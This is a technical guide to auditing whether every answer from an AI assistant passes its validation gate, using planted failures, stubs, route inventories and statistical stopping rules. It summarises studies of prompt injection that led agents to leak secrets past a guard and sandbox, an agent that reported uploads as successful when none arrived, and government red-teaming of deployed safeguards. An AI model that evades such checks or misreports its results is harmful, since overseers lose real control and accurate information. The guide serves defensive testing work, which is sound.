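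Web applications are also harder because each one has its own rules about who may see what. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, used a language model to read those rules from the code, but didn't let it decide whether the code was safe. In their tool, FLINT, the model lists the stored objects that each request can reach and the checks that seem to protect them. A conventional program then verifies in the code that each check concerns the right user and object, ends the request if it fails, and runs on every path to the object. The model can flag an access as suspect, but only a verified check can clear it. The researchers describe their standard as complete mediation, limited to the objects that a request selects.

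FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, and the researchers confirmed each one by reproducing it on their own copy. Only 40 came from a missing check. In 41, the code checked the wrong object, and in nine, a failed check did not stop the request. For a validation gate, the equivalents would be a verdict on the wrong text and a verdict that no code enforces. An auditor who looked only for routes that never call the checker would miss both.

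Yang and colleagues measured false alarms by running several tools on code with 69 known flaws, before and after the repairs. A good tool flags the flawed version but not the repaired one. The percentages are averages over 35 projects.

| Tool | Flawed versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, a scanner that matches patterns in code | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| FLINT's language model, asked directly for flaws | 46.7% | 11.1% |
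| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex CLI, a coding agent | 97.1% | 22.9% |

Semgrep's standard rules flagged flawed and repaired code almost equally often, so its alarms did little to distinguish the two. FLINT did much better than its model alone, but it often failed to recognise that a new check was good enough. The researchers ran FLINT on these examples while developing it, so it may do worse on unfamiliar code.

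FLINT's reports can be long. In five whole applications, it raised a definite finding on 385 of 786 request handlers (49%). It ranks its findings so that reviewers can start with the most likely, and it put 42 handlers in the top group. In a separate set, the researchers read all 37 top-ranked findings on handlers that shared a file with a known flaw. They judged five to be false alarms and eight to be real but minor. The other 24 repeated the known flaw.

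The coding agents ran on the same model as FLINT and had the best results in the table, but the researchers had told them which handler to examine. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, gave an agent no such help. They collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source projects and asked the agent to audit each project from end to end. The projects had a median of 151,000 lines of server code and 220 routes. The agent found three of the flaws. It was allowed 200 steps but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the job finished.

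ABSENTIA, the researchers' own tool, uses the same model as that agent but makes it list the application's routes first and then examine them one at a time. It found 19 of the 30 flaws, but for two of them it also reported the flaw in the repaired version, so it told the two versions apart in 17 cases. Semgrep and another standard scanner, CodeQL, found none of the flaws, although Semgrep produced 6,398 findings. After testing the parts of their method separately, the researchers attributed the improvement in detection to working route by route.

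About half of ABSENTIA's findings may be false alarms, since a second language model confirmed only 51% of them. Results also vary between runs. On eight smaller applications, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, and five runs combined found only 75%.

A grounding gate should be easier to check with a scanner than these permission systems because its rule is the same in every application. Every release needs a passing verdict on the released text, whereas the rule for who may read an invoice varies between applications. An owner can write a custom scanner rule for the gate, for example by allowing only one function to call the mail server and requiring that function to verify the verdict. CodeQL and Semgrep got their poor results with general rules, and Yang and colleagues note that such tools rely on each project to write rules for its own logic. However, none of these studies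 tested a rule for a validation gate, and a scanner can't check supplier code that the company doesn't have.

Tools that use a language model also depend on the list of routes. Of the 11 flaws that ABSENTIA missed, three were on routes that it never listed, so no later step could have found them. FLINT guarantees that only a verified check clears an access, but this guarantee covers only the accesses that its model lists. When Yang and colleagues substituted a larger model, it listed no accesses for 22 of 141 pieces of code, compared with six for the original. With the larger model, FLINT flagged the flawed version and cleared the repaired one for 29.6% of flaws, down from 62.8%, although the researchers had written their instructions for the smaller model.

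An auditor can therefore compare a tool's list of routes with the company's own inventory before reading the findings. If the tool never listed the old mobile API, a clean report doesn't cover it.

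## Testing the running system

The search on paper found three gaps in the benefits assistant: the nightly digest, the old mobile API and the console's "skip check" option. It missed a fourth because the auditor's graph had no arrow for a time limit in another team's library. A test of the running system can find such a gap without anyone reading the library. The tester makes the assistant produce an answer that the gate should stop, then checks whether it gets through.

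### The planted failure

A planted failure is harmless text that the tester knows the checker will reject. For the benefits assistant, it might be "Employees may carry over 412 days of leave (ref. K7-014)." The number is absurd, so anyone who sees it by accident is unlikely to act on it. Each attempt has its own reference, so the tester can find it in the assistant's output and the checker's records.

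The tester takes these steps at each entrance:

1. Send the planted failure straight to the checker, with the passages the assistant would normally supply, and confirm that it fails by a wide margin.
2. Arrange for the model's answer to be the planted failure, and start a request at the entrance.
3. Look where the answer should arrive, such as a browser window or a mailbox, and record whether the text got there and when.
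4. Search the checker's records for a verdict on that exact text, and note the verdict and its time.
5. Send a correct answer with a new reference through the same entrance, and confirm that it arrives.

The margin in step 1 matters because a sentence that scores 0.68 against a threshold of 0.7 might pass the next day with slightly different passages. Without step 5, a broken entrance would look like one with a perfect gate.

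Step 4 asks for the exact text because the handler may have cut or reworded the answer before submitting it. The tester can compare hashes, short codes computed from a text that change if even one character changes. If the checker keeps no record of what it examined, a small program placed in front of it can store a hash of each text it receives.

### Four outcomes

| Did the text come out? | Is there a verdict on it? | What this means |
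|---|---|---|
| Held | Yes | If the verdict was "fail", the gate worked on this attempt |
| Released | No | The text never reached the checker, or the system didn't wait for a verdict |
| Released | Yes | If the verdict was "fail", it came too late or no code obeyed it. If it was "pass", the checker probably received the wrong passages or settings |
| Held | No | Something other than a verdict stopped the text, so this attempt didn't test the gate |

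The last outcome is the misleading one because it looks like success. Suppose the tester sends the old mobile API the message "Tell me I can carry over 412 days of leave." The model has the policy in its prompt and answers that the limit is five days. The answer is correct, so a hurried tester might mark the API as safe. But the API has no check, so the next mistake the model makes there will reach the user.

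A content filter at the model provider, a spam filter on the mail server or a crash can also stop a planted failure. Systems with several protections are becoming more common. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, in its second key update, that developers are combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one of them fails. These extra protections make it harder to tell from a single held answer whether the gate worked.

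The tester can find out which layer acted by switching off the other layers in a test environment and trying again. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this while still accounting for the layer that is off. Its hypothetical developer bans users who make suspicious requests, but bans would keep interrupting the testers. In the main test, the developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. A separate group of testers measures how hard it is to get round a ban, and the developer uses that result to set the penalty.

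The benefits company should be careful about counting other layers as protection. A filter for abusive language might stop one planted failure because it contains an odd word, but would let through a polite sentence with the wrong number of days.

### Replacing the model with a stub

A stub, a small program that stands in for the model and always returns the planted failure, is a more reliable way to get a bad answer than asking the model to state something false. The tester changes the model's address in the test environment so that every caller reaches the stub. If a caller asks for streaming, the stub should send the text in pieces, as the real model would.

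The stub should also record every call. If an entrance gives a sensible answer about leave after the change, it must be reaching a model through a connection the tester didn't know about. If the planted failure doesn't get through an entrance but the stub has no record of a call, the request stopped before it reached the model, so the gate had no output to check.

This method doesn't work if the provider runs the check as part of the model call, as Amazon Bedrock can, because replacing the model would remove the gate too. The tester can instead keep the real model and raise the grounding threshold to its maximum, which is 0.99 on Bedrock. Many ordinary answers will then fail the check, and the tester can see whether the system still returns any of them.

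A stub also leaves out whatever the real model and its provider contribute to safety, so the tester should run some requests with the real model in place. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems, recommends documenting the results of attempts to defeat the safeguards, either all together or one component at a time. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, also from the institute, explains that testing everything at once is often impractical, so a developer may have to test the parts separately and combine the results.

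Testing is the third step in the institute's five-step process. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, and against whom, and then lists the safeguards it plans to use. Next it gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wrote this process for companies that build the most advanced models and want to prevent misuse. The owner of a benefits assistant can follow the same order, stating the claim to test in the first step and listing the routes as part of the second.

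### Thirty tests of the benefits assistant

A route that holds the planted failure on an ordinary request may release it when something else changes. The tester therefore tries all six entrances under five conditions:

- **Ordinary request.** Every component is working.
- **Streamed reply.** The stub sends its text in pieces.
- **Missing passages.** The document search returns nothing.
- **Checker unavailable.** A program in the checker's place accepts each answer but never replies.
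- **Skip option set.** The request includes the field that the staff console uses for "skip check".

Once the stub is ready, running all 30 combinations takes less time than deciding which to leave out. The 30 include some that seem pointless, such as sending text to the digest job in pieces, which the stub can do even though nobody watches the digest being written.

The results might look like this. "Held" on its own means the checker recorded a "fail" on that exact text. None of the released texts had a verdict.

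| Entrance | Ordinary request | Streamed reply | Missing passages | Checker unavailable | Skip option set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | Held | Held | Held, no verdict | Released | Held |
| Current mobile API | Held | Held | Held, no verdict | Released | Held |
| Partner API | Held | Held | Held, no verdict | Released | Held |
| Staff console | Held | Held | Held, no verdict | Released | Released |
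| Nightly email digest | Released | Released | Released | Released | Released |
| Old mobile API | Released | Released | Released | Released | Released |

The assistant released the planted failure in 15 of the 30 cells. Ten of these came from the digest and the old mobile API, which release everything because they never call the checker. Four came from the entrances that share a handler, when the checker was unavailable. The last came from the console with "skip check" on.

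These 15 releases come from four faults. The auditor had already found the digest, the old API and the console option on paper. The fourth is the two-second time limit in the network library, which was missing from the graph.

The tester found this fault partly because she made the checker unresponsive instead of shutting it down. If she had shut it down, the connection would have failed at once, and the library might have raised an error that stopped the handler before it released anything. She would then have recorded four held answers and missed the fault. It is therefore worth testing both a checker that refuses connections and one that doesn't reply. If the checker is slow, a "fail" may appear in the records a few seconds after the answer has gone out, and the problem will be visible only from the recorded times.

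In the four cells marked "Held, no verdict", the stub recorded no call. The handler's code shows the preset message without calling the model when the search returns nothing. This design is sensible, but it means these cells provide no evidence about the gate. To test the gate, the tester could have the search return one irrelevant passage so that the handler calls the model.

The three held answers in the last column also support an assumption behind the auditor's graph, that the handler accepts the skip option only from the console. The tester included the option in requests from web chat, the phone app and the partner API, and the handler ignored it each time.

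Half the cells released the planted failure, but the cells carry very different amounts of traffic, so the share of all bad answers that escape may not be half. In the earlier calculation, 970 of every 1,000 unsupported answers went through the shared handler and 30 through the digest. The library fault would release as many as the digest if the checker took longer than two seconds on about 3.1% of requests (30 ÷ 970). The company can find the true percentage in the handler's timing records. If it is 10%, the library fault releases about 97 of the 1,000 unsupported answers, more than three times as many as the digest.

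### A published test of combined protections

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, ran a comparable experiment on an AI agent, a model that can edit files, run commands and send requests to other computers. They gave the agent small software tasks, some legitimate and some containing an attack. In the attack tasks, some of the material the agent read contained an instruction to change a protected file or send out a made-up secret.

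The researchers compared several protections. A guard examined each action before the agent carried it out. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, blocked network access and protected certain files. Because the sandbox also prevented legitimate uploads, they added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sent any request the guard had approved. In the last arrangement, the system also blocked any request that contained a complete line from the secret file.

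The first experiment had 110 runs and the second had 300.

| Protection | Attack runs that caused harm, first experiment | Legitimate runs that succeeded, first experiment | Attack runs that caused harm, second experiment | Legitimate runs that succeeded, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
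| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with the line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all the observed harm, but every legitimate task that needed an upload failed. Adding the mediator restored the uploads but also let secrets out. The guard approved requests by destination without examining their contents, and the mediator then sent them by a route the sandbox didn't control. Singh and Srinivasa classify this partly as a failure of complete mediation. The line check failed in two runs of the same task, when the agent sent the secret without the rest of its line.

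The researchers measured harm by putting a new secret in each run, storing what arrived at their own receiving servers, and comparing the files before and after. They didn't rely on the guard's or the sandbox's logs. A later experiment showed the risk of trusting a system's own reports. A stricter rule blocked four uploads, and each time the agent reported that it had published successfully, although the servers had received nothing. Two of the four uploads were legitimate, and the rule had rejected them because of how the agent wrote a line break. A tester who sent only bad content would have missed these wrongful rejections and counted the rule as a complete success.

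Some of the difficulties in these experiments also apply to testing a validation gate. In the first experiment, only half the attack runs caused harm when the system had no protection. If an attack never works on an unprotected system, its failure on a protected one is no evidence that the protection stopped it. A stub that produces the bad text every time avoids this problem.

A follow-up of 80 runs used a ready-made guard that submitted some actions to a judge, with the same model serving as agent and judge. In 12 runs, the judge didn't return a readable verdict, so the guard blocked the action, as it was set to do. The researchers left these runs unscored instead of counting them as successes. With the mediator in place, secrets leaked in two of the seven attack runs that could be scored. If secrets had also leaked in the five unscored attack runs, the total would have been seven of 12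 attack runs.

When they replayed the judge's inputs, the judge ran out of space for its reply in the same 12 cases. With more space, it returned "block" every time. Even then, it would not have stopped the two leaks through the mediator, because the guard had never sent it those requests.

In a separate study of 72 runs, the researchers' own detector also missed three leaks in which the secret was encoded. The researchers found these only later, by decoding the stored messages. A tester who searches for "K7-014" will likewise miss an answer if a program drops that reference while translating or shortening the text. She should read some of the output in full, especially on routes where a program rewrites it.

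The study used a single model and attacks written by hand, and repeated each task only twice. The researchers calculate that seeing no harm in 14 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19% on those tasks. The results show that a second route can undo a protection, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Switching the check off

The 30 tests show how the assistant behaves now. A company also needs to know whether it would notice if someone broke the gate next month. To find out, an engineer switches off the gate's check in a test environment and runs the company's existing automated tests. If they all still pass, none of them depends on the check.

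Suppose the benefits company has 240 automated tests, and all of them pass with the check off. This is probably because every test uses a correct answer, which reaches the employee with or without the check. Many teams also replace the real checker with a stub that approves everything, because calls to the checker cost money and slow the tests down. Their tests would give the same results if a developer deleted the check.

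The company should then add a test that sends a planted failure through web chat and expects the preset message. This test passes with the check on and fails with it off. The engineer can repeat the exercise with other kinds of damage, such as making the handler ignore the verdict or deleting the call to the checker. (Programmers call this mutation testing: they break a program on purpose to find out whether its tests detect the fault.)

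The tests that fail also show which routes the company is watching. If switching off the check makes tests fail for web chat and the partner API but not for the console, the console probably has no test that depends on the gate. A planted-failure test for the digest will fail even with the check on, until the company repairs that route.

### Protecting real users

The tester needs written permission from whoever is responsible for the assistant. The permission should name the entrances, accounts and dates, and someone who can stop the test. The benefits company can't give permission for systems it doesn't own. An outside firm runs the software that uses the partner API, so the tester should either get that firm's agreement or write a small program to replace the software during the test. The model provider and the mail service may have their own rules on testing.

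Most testing is best done on a separate copy of the assistant. If a planted failure went through the real digest job, for example, every employee on the mailing list would get an email saying that 412 days carry over. Replacing the list with one test address may not be enough, because the code might add other recipients. It is safer to connect the copy to a mail server that stores messages but cannot deliver them, and to block the copy's other outside connections.

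Even organisations that specialise in testing have to maintain this kind of isolation. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute published an update on security changes to its own evaluations of advanced AI and on the work that remained.

A separate copy may also differ from the real system. Clymer and colleagues include among the claims a developer has to defend that the safeguards tested are a conservative stand-in for those in use, so that the test doesn't make the real system look safer than it is. The benefits company's copy might have a newer version of the library with a longer time limit, or might lack the old mobile API. The tester should compare versions and settings before relying on the results.

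She can also make a limited check on the live system without sending anything false. She asks an ordinary question from a test account, then looks for a verdict on the exact answer she received. Finding one doesn't prove that the system would have acted on a "fail", but if there is none, the answer reached her unchecked.

Afterwards, the tester searches for the references and deletes the planted text from databases, stored answers and chat histories. The search index matters most because if a planted answer got into it, the assistant could later retrieve the sentence about 412 days as a source, and the grounding check would approve answers based on it.

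She also has to undo every change made for the test, such as altered thresholds, disabled filters and the accounts she created. A test account that nobody removes can become one of the forgotten exemptions that cause bypasses. The company should keep a separate record of each attempt, with the text, the times and any verdict, so that someone else can check the conclusions and repeat the test after repairs.

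### Who should run the tests

The engineer who wrote the shared handler believes it holds answers when the checker fails, so she is less likely than a colleague from another team to wonder what the library does after two seconds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends keeping the people who test protections separate from those who develop them, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. The testers can be another team in the company or an outside partner. The paper also suggests giving them advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections, to make up for the greater effort an attacker might invest.

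Testers need motivation as well as skill. Clymer and colleagues warn that testers who work for a developer or own shares in it may not want to delay a release, and that testers can get bored and stop looking. They propose hiring people with a record of defeating safeguards and paying them a bonus for success, alongside a public competition that rewards only successful attempts. A public competition would be excessive for a benefits assistant, but the company can at least choose a tester whose own deadline doesn't depend on the launch.

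The AI Security Institute's guidance allows third parties to either gather the evidence or assess evidence the developer has gathered. The second option is cheaper. An outside reviewer could read the 30 results, choose five cells and repeat them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testing led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation.

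Those flaws were bypasses, and OpenAI fixed them by changing the configuration. OpenAI describes the end-to-end testing of the whole product as especially beneficial. Testing the moderation models alone would have shown how well they classified content, but would have missed content that never reached them. Other reports led OpenAI to improve the models themselves.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, they could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then found that the flaws could be combined with an attack on the AI agent, which succeeded about half the time. The other protections had made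 real flaws look harmless, as also happens when a planted failure is held without a verdict. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI gave the UK testers help that an ordinary attacker would not have. It provided unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some guardrails removed, let the testers read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off selected protections and account bans. OpenAI says this let them find some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find. An owner who gives testers the same advantages should expect them to find more faults, and should ask who could reach each one without that help.

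Both governments have confirmed the collaboration. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* acknowledges that the institute received non-public tools and safeguard details, and NIST credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements. The description of the configuration flaws is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't say how many there were or how long they had been open.

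## Deciding whether the search has gone far enough

The tests found four faults in the benefits assistant, and the company has to decide whether to keep looking. If another round finds nothing, there may be nothing left, or the auditor may be looking in the wrong places. Statistical methods can quantify some of that doubt, but each one relies on assumptions about how the search worked, and the routes an auditor most needs to find tend to violate those assumptions.

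### What a clean sample shows

An owner can randomly sample the answers a system released last month and check whether the gate recorded a pass for the exact text of each one. If it did for every answer in the sample, the owner can estimate an upper bound on the share of answers released unchecked.

Suppose a share p of all releases is unchecked. A random sample of n releases contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

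95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 3,000 clean releases, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would be clean less than 5% of the time.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, but also advises researchers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. An owner should ask this too, because if the program that matches answers to verdicts detects only half of the unchecked answers, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n.

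The owner can use the bound to estimate how many bad answers the system will release. For a system that releases 40,000 answers a month, 0.1% is 40 unchecked answers. If 5% of the model's answers are unsupported, about two of those 40 would be unsupported. Two a month may be tolerable for questions about employee leave but not for questions about drug doses.

A random sample can easily miss a rare route. If a route carries one release in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 misses it about 97% of the time, and the owner would need to sample about 300,000 releases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Normal traffic doesn't use the assistant's old mobile API, so no sample of that traffic would include it, but someone could still choose that route.

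How the owner draws the sample matters as much as its size. The sample has to come from the release points, such as the mail server's own records, because the shared handler's log leaves out the digest. If 3,000 employees receive the same digest, their emails count as one observation, because they all contain the same text from one run of one job. A sample from a month when the checker was never slow can't show what happens when it is slow.

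The rule doesn't apply to the 30 tests of the assistant, because the tester chose the conditions instead of drawing them at random. She would also gain little by repeating one test 3,000 times, because the handler would probably do the same thing each time and she would learn nothing about the other conditions.

### Estimating the missing routes from the overlap

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the population. This is capture-recapture, and Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, give its simplest formula:

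N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of animals in both, and N is the estimated population.

Briand and colleagues trace the method's use in software to Mills, who added artificial faults to a program and counted how many the testers found. Critics objected that artificial faults are easier to find than real ones. Basin instead used two testers and treated the first tester's finds as the marked animals. In *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992), Eick, Loader and colleagues then applied capture-recapture to inspections, in which several people separately check a document for mistakes.

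An auditor can estimate how many routes remain unfound by comparing two inventories. Suppose a code review finds 40 routes, a traffic analysis finds 35, and 28 routes appear in both. The traffic analysis found 28 of the code review's 40 routes, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all routes, there are 50 in total (35 ÷ 0.7). The two inventories contain 47 different routes between them (40 + 35 − 28), so about three remain unfound.

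That figure is less precise than it looks. Even if every assumption held, a standard approximation gives a 95% range that extends to about 54 routes, or seven unfound. The estimate also depends on matching the two lists correctly. If the auditor missed three matches because the lists named the routes differently, the overlap would fall to 25 and the estimate would rise to 56. The two inventories should also cover the same period, since a route that opened or closed between them can't appear in both.

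#### Why the estimate runs low

The formula assumes that all routes are equally easy to find and that a route in one inventory is no more likely than any other to be in the second. In practice, busy, well-documented routes are easy to find in both the code and the traffic, while forgotten ones are hard to find in either. The overlap then consists mostly of easy-to-find routes, so both inventories look more complete than they are.

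Suppose a deployment has 50 routes, half of them busy and half quiet. Each inventory finds 80% of the busy routes and 20% of the quiet ones.

| | Busy routes | Quiet routes | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Found by code review | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Found by traffic analysis | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Found by both | 16 | 1 | 17 |

The estimate is 25 × 25 ÷ 17, or about 37. The inventories found 33 different routes, so the auditor would conclude that four remain, when 17 actually do.

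The estimate gets worse if both methods are certain to miss the same routes. The benefits company's main code repository and its request logs reveal the same four of the assistant's six entrances. The estimate is 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, which suggests the inventory is complete. The two missing entrances are the digest and the old mobile API, and neither runs the check.

Studies of software inspections found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attributed it to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected, and compared the estimates with the known number of defects. They found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates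 could be substantial. For four or more inspectors, they recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, reported that most evaluations reached the same recommendation, but that the field needed more experience of using the method in practice.

An auditor with two inventories should therefore treat an estimate of "about three remain" as a reason to keep searching rather than as a count. Using more sources helps. An owner who has code, specifications, traffic logs, cloud permissions and network records could treat them as five inspectors. The best sources to combine are ones that miss different entrances. The list of accounts allowed to call the model, for example, led to both entrances that the code and the logs had missed.

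### Residual risk

Fuzzing tests a program automatically by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme (2018) noted in *Assurance in Software Testing* that fuzzing never finishes by itself, so users want to know when they can safely stop. Some residual risk remains even after a campaign that has found no bugs. Lee and Böhme (2025) define this risk in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* as the probability that the next input will trigger a bug.

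Nobody can measure that probability directly, because it depends on bugs that nobody has found. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, estimated an upper limit for it with a method that ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. A path through the program takes the place of a species, and the paths that have turned up exactly once indicate how many are still missing. If there are f₁ of these after n inputs, then

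chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ f₁ ÷ n

This is the Good-Turing estimator. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug counts as taking a new path, so the chance of finding a bug can't be higher than the chance of finding a new path.

Böhme tried it on a program that reads image files. The fuzzer found no crashes, and its progress looked like this:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
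|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new path | about 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last row makes the search look less complete after 24 hours than after 12, although the estimated chance of a new path had fallen by about 90%. Auditors who stop because they haven't found anything for a week are relying on the same kind of signal.

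The method also works for a deployment that records which components each answer passes through. Suppose a company traces 20,000 random answers and finds six paths that occurred only once. The chance that the next answer takes an unfamiliar path is about 6 ÷ 20,000, or 0.03%. At 1,000 answers a day, a new path should turn up every three or four days, so it is worth tracing for longer. If all 20,000 answers had passing verdicts, the 3 ÷ n rule would give a lower figure, 0.015%, but that is an upper bound on the rate of unchecked releases. The Good-Turing figure estimates the share of traffic that uses paths the auditor hasn't seen, whether or not those paths run the check. The auditor can also examine the six rare paths first.

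Böhme's claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. In a deployment, the corresponding limit is the traffic the company traces, so a program on a developer's laptop that leaves no trace can't appear among the rare paths.

The auditor's own tests don't belong in the calculation either, because an auditor who finds one forgotten API may then look for others like it. Many fuzzers adapt in the same way, generating more inputs like those that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk in that case, and that reaching an acceptable level might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

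Lee and Böhme found that the estimate can also be too high if one test counts as many discoveries. In their example, the first run of a program covers 23 pieces of code, all new, so the estimated probability is 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once, and their median error was a fifth of the older method's. A company that traces answers can avoid the problem by counting each answer's whole path as one item.

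Researchers haven't settled when to stop fuzzing. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to test one proposed signal, the point at which the number of program elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. They say it is still an open problem to work out the most code a fuzzer can reach in real programs.

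### Arguing that no other route can exist

All these methods reason from what a search found. A structural argument starts from how the system works and tries to show that an unchecked answer has no way out. For the company's benefits emails, once it has rebuilt the way it sends them, the argument might be:

1. The mail server accepts benefits emails from only one account.
2. Only one function has that account's password.
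3. That function sends a text only if the checker has passed that exact text.
4. Only two named administrators can change any of this.

If all four statements are true, every benefits email from that server has passed the check, unless one of those administrators interfered. The auditor doesn't need to find every program that writes benefits emails, because the server will reject any that lacks the password, even an obscure one.

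With this argument, an auditor can check four statements instead of searching the whole system. She can check the first by trying to send an email from another account and confirming that the server refuses it. The second is harder to establish, because a password may have been copied into a script. The argument also doesn't cover other mail services that a team might sign up for.

Böhme makes a similar contrast between fuzzing and formal verification, which uses software to try to prove that a program has a property for every possible input. A completed proof covers untested inputs, but only for what was proved. He cites the theft of $31 million in July 2017 from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a flaw in the implementation of a formally verified protocol. In a conference tutorial, Lee says that formal methods often struggle with large modern systems. A short argument about a few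 release points is more manageable than a proof about a whole deployment.

Sampling is enough when the owner is concerned with accidents, knows how much harm one bad answer does, and can accept the bound it gives. Overlap and rare paths can help the auditor decide whether to keep searching, but neither justifies promising that every answer passes. If a person could profit from finding an unchecked route, or if one bad release would be intolerable, the owner needs a structural argument for each release point that person could use. A company can use both, for instance sampling for staff web chat and a structural argument for the partner API.

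### When to stop

A fuzzing team can stop when discoveries become rare enough. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of ending a campaign when it covers fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. An audit of a few dozen routes produces too few discoveries for a rule like that, so its owner needs stopping conditions that someone can verify.

A reasonable minimum is that two people have made independent inventories, that the auditor has traced every release point back to its entrances, and that the last round of searching found no new cause. To keep the inventories independent, the two people should work from different records and not see each other's lists.

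The last condition concerns causes rather than individual routes. If a round turns up another old API without a check, the cause is already known and the auditor can search for more cases. The two-second time limit was a new cause, so the company needs another round, in which the auditor checks whether each route treats a missing verdict as a pass, including routes that seemed safe before.

A round of searching may find no new causes simply because it was careless. To test the search, a colleague could add five dummy routes that bypass the gate to a separate copy of the system, without telling the auditor where they are. If she finds only two, the search is too weak to justify stopping. Finding all five is less informative, because planted routes may be easier to find than real ones, which is also the old objection to Mills's artificial faults. The colleague should therefore hide some of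 them in places like scheduled jobs and library settings, and should delete the copy after the test.

How much more work is needed depends on how much harm a bypass could cause. For an internal assistant whose mistakes mostly waste people's time, the minimum and a clean random sample may be enough. If answers go to customers or commit the company to payments, the owner should add a structural argument for every release point that outsiders can reach. If the system takes actions that nobody can reverse, every release point needs a structural argument before the system goes live. The owner should choose the rule before the audit begins, because almost any result can look good enough when a launch date is near.

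### Writing down the result

An auditor who writes only "We tested the gate and found no bypasses" leaves out which system she tested and where she looked. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a better model. It describes a system that puts a shared checkpoint in front of AI agents' actions, such as taps on a screen and calls to other software. The system's guarantee covers only "instrumented" actions, meaning those that pass through components fitted with the checkpoint. A table lists what is in and out of scope, and puts behaviour that bypasses the checkpoint out of scope.

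The researchers are just as open about missing evidence. Of 100 runs on a simulated Android phone, two left no usable record. The researchers reported those two separately and calculated an accuracy of 90.8% from the other 98, so readers can work out that counting the two as failures would give 89%. The paper also states that reviewers examined the agents' actions in only 50 of the runs.

The title is less careful, since it implies "system-wide safety boundaries". Chen and colleagues also don't measure how many actions avoid the instrumented components, which an audit for bypass routes has to find out. An owner can copy how they state the scope but still needs evidence about what lies outside it.

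For the benefits assistant, before any repairs, the result might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No benefits answer reaches anyone without a passing grounding verdict on that exact text |
| Result | False, because of the four gaps below |
| Version | Shared handler 4.2, network library 2.9, both thresholds at 0.7 |
| Date | 14 to 18 September 2026 |
| Routes covered | Six entrances and three release points, each under five conditions, on a separate copy of the system |
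| What held | Web chat, the current mobile API, the partner API and the console with "skip check" off, for ordinary and streamed requests while the checker was responding |
| Known gaps | The nightly digest; the old mobile API; the console's "skip check" option; any answer through the shared handler when the checker takes longer than two seconds |
| Assumptions | The copy matches the live system; the list of accounts that can call the model is complete |
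| Not tested | The gate when the search finds no passages, because the handler never called the model; what the partner's software does with an answer after receiving it |

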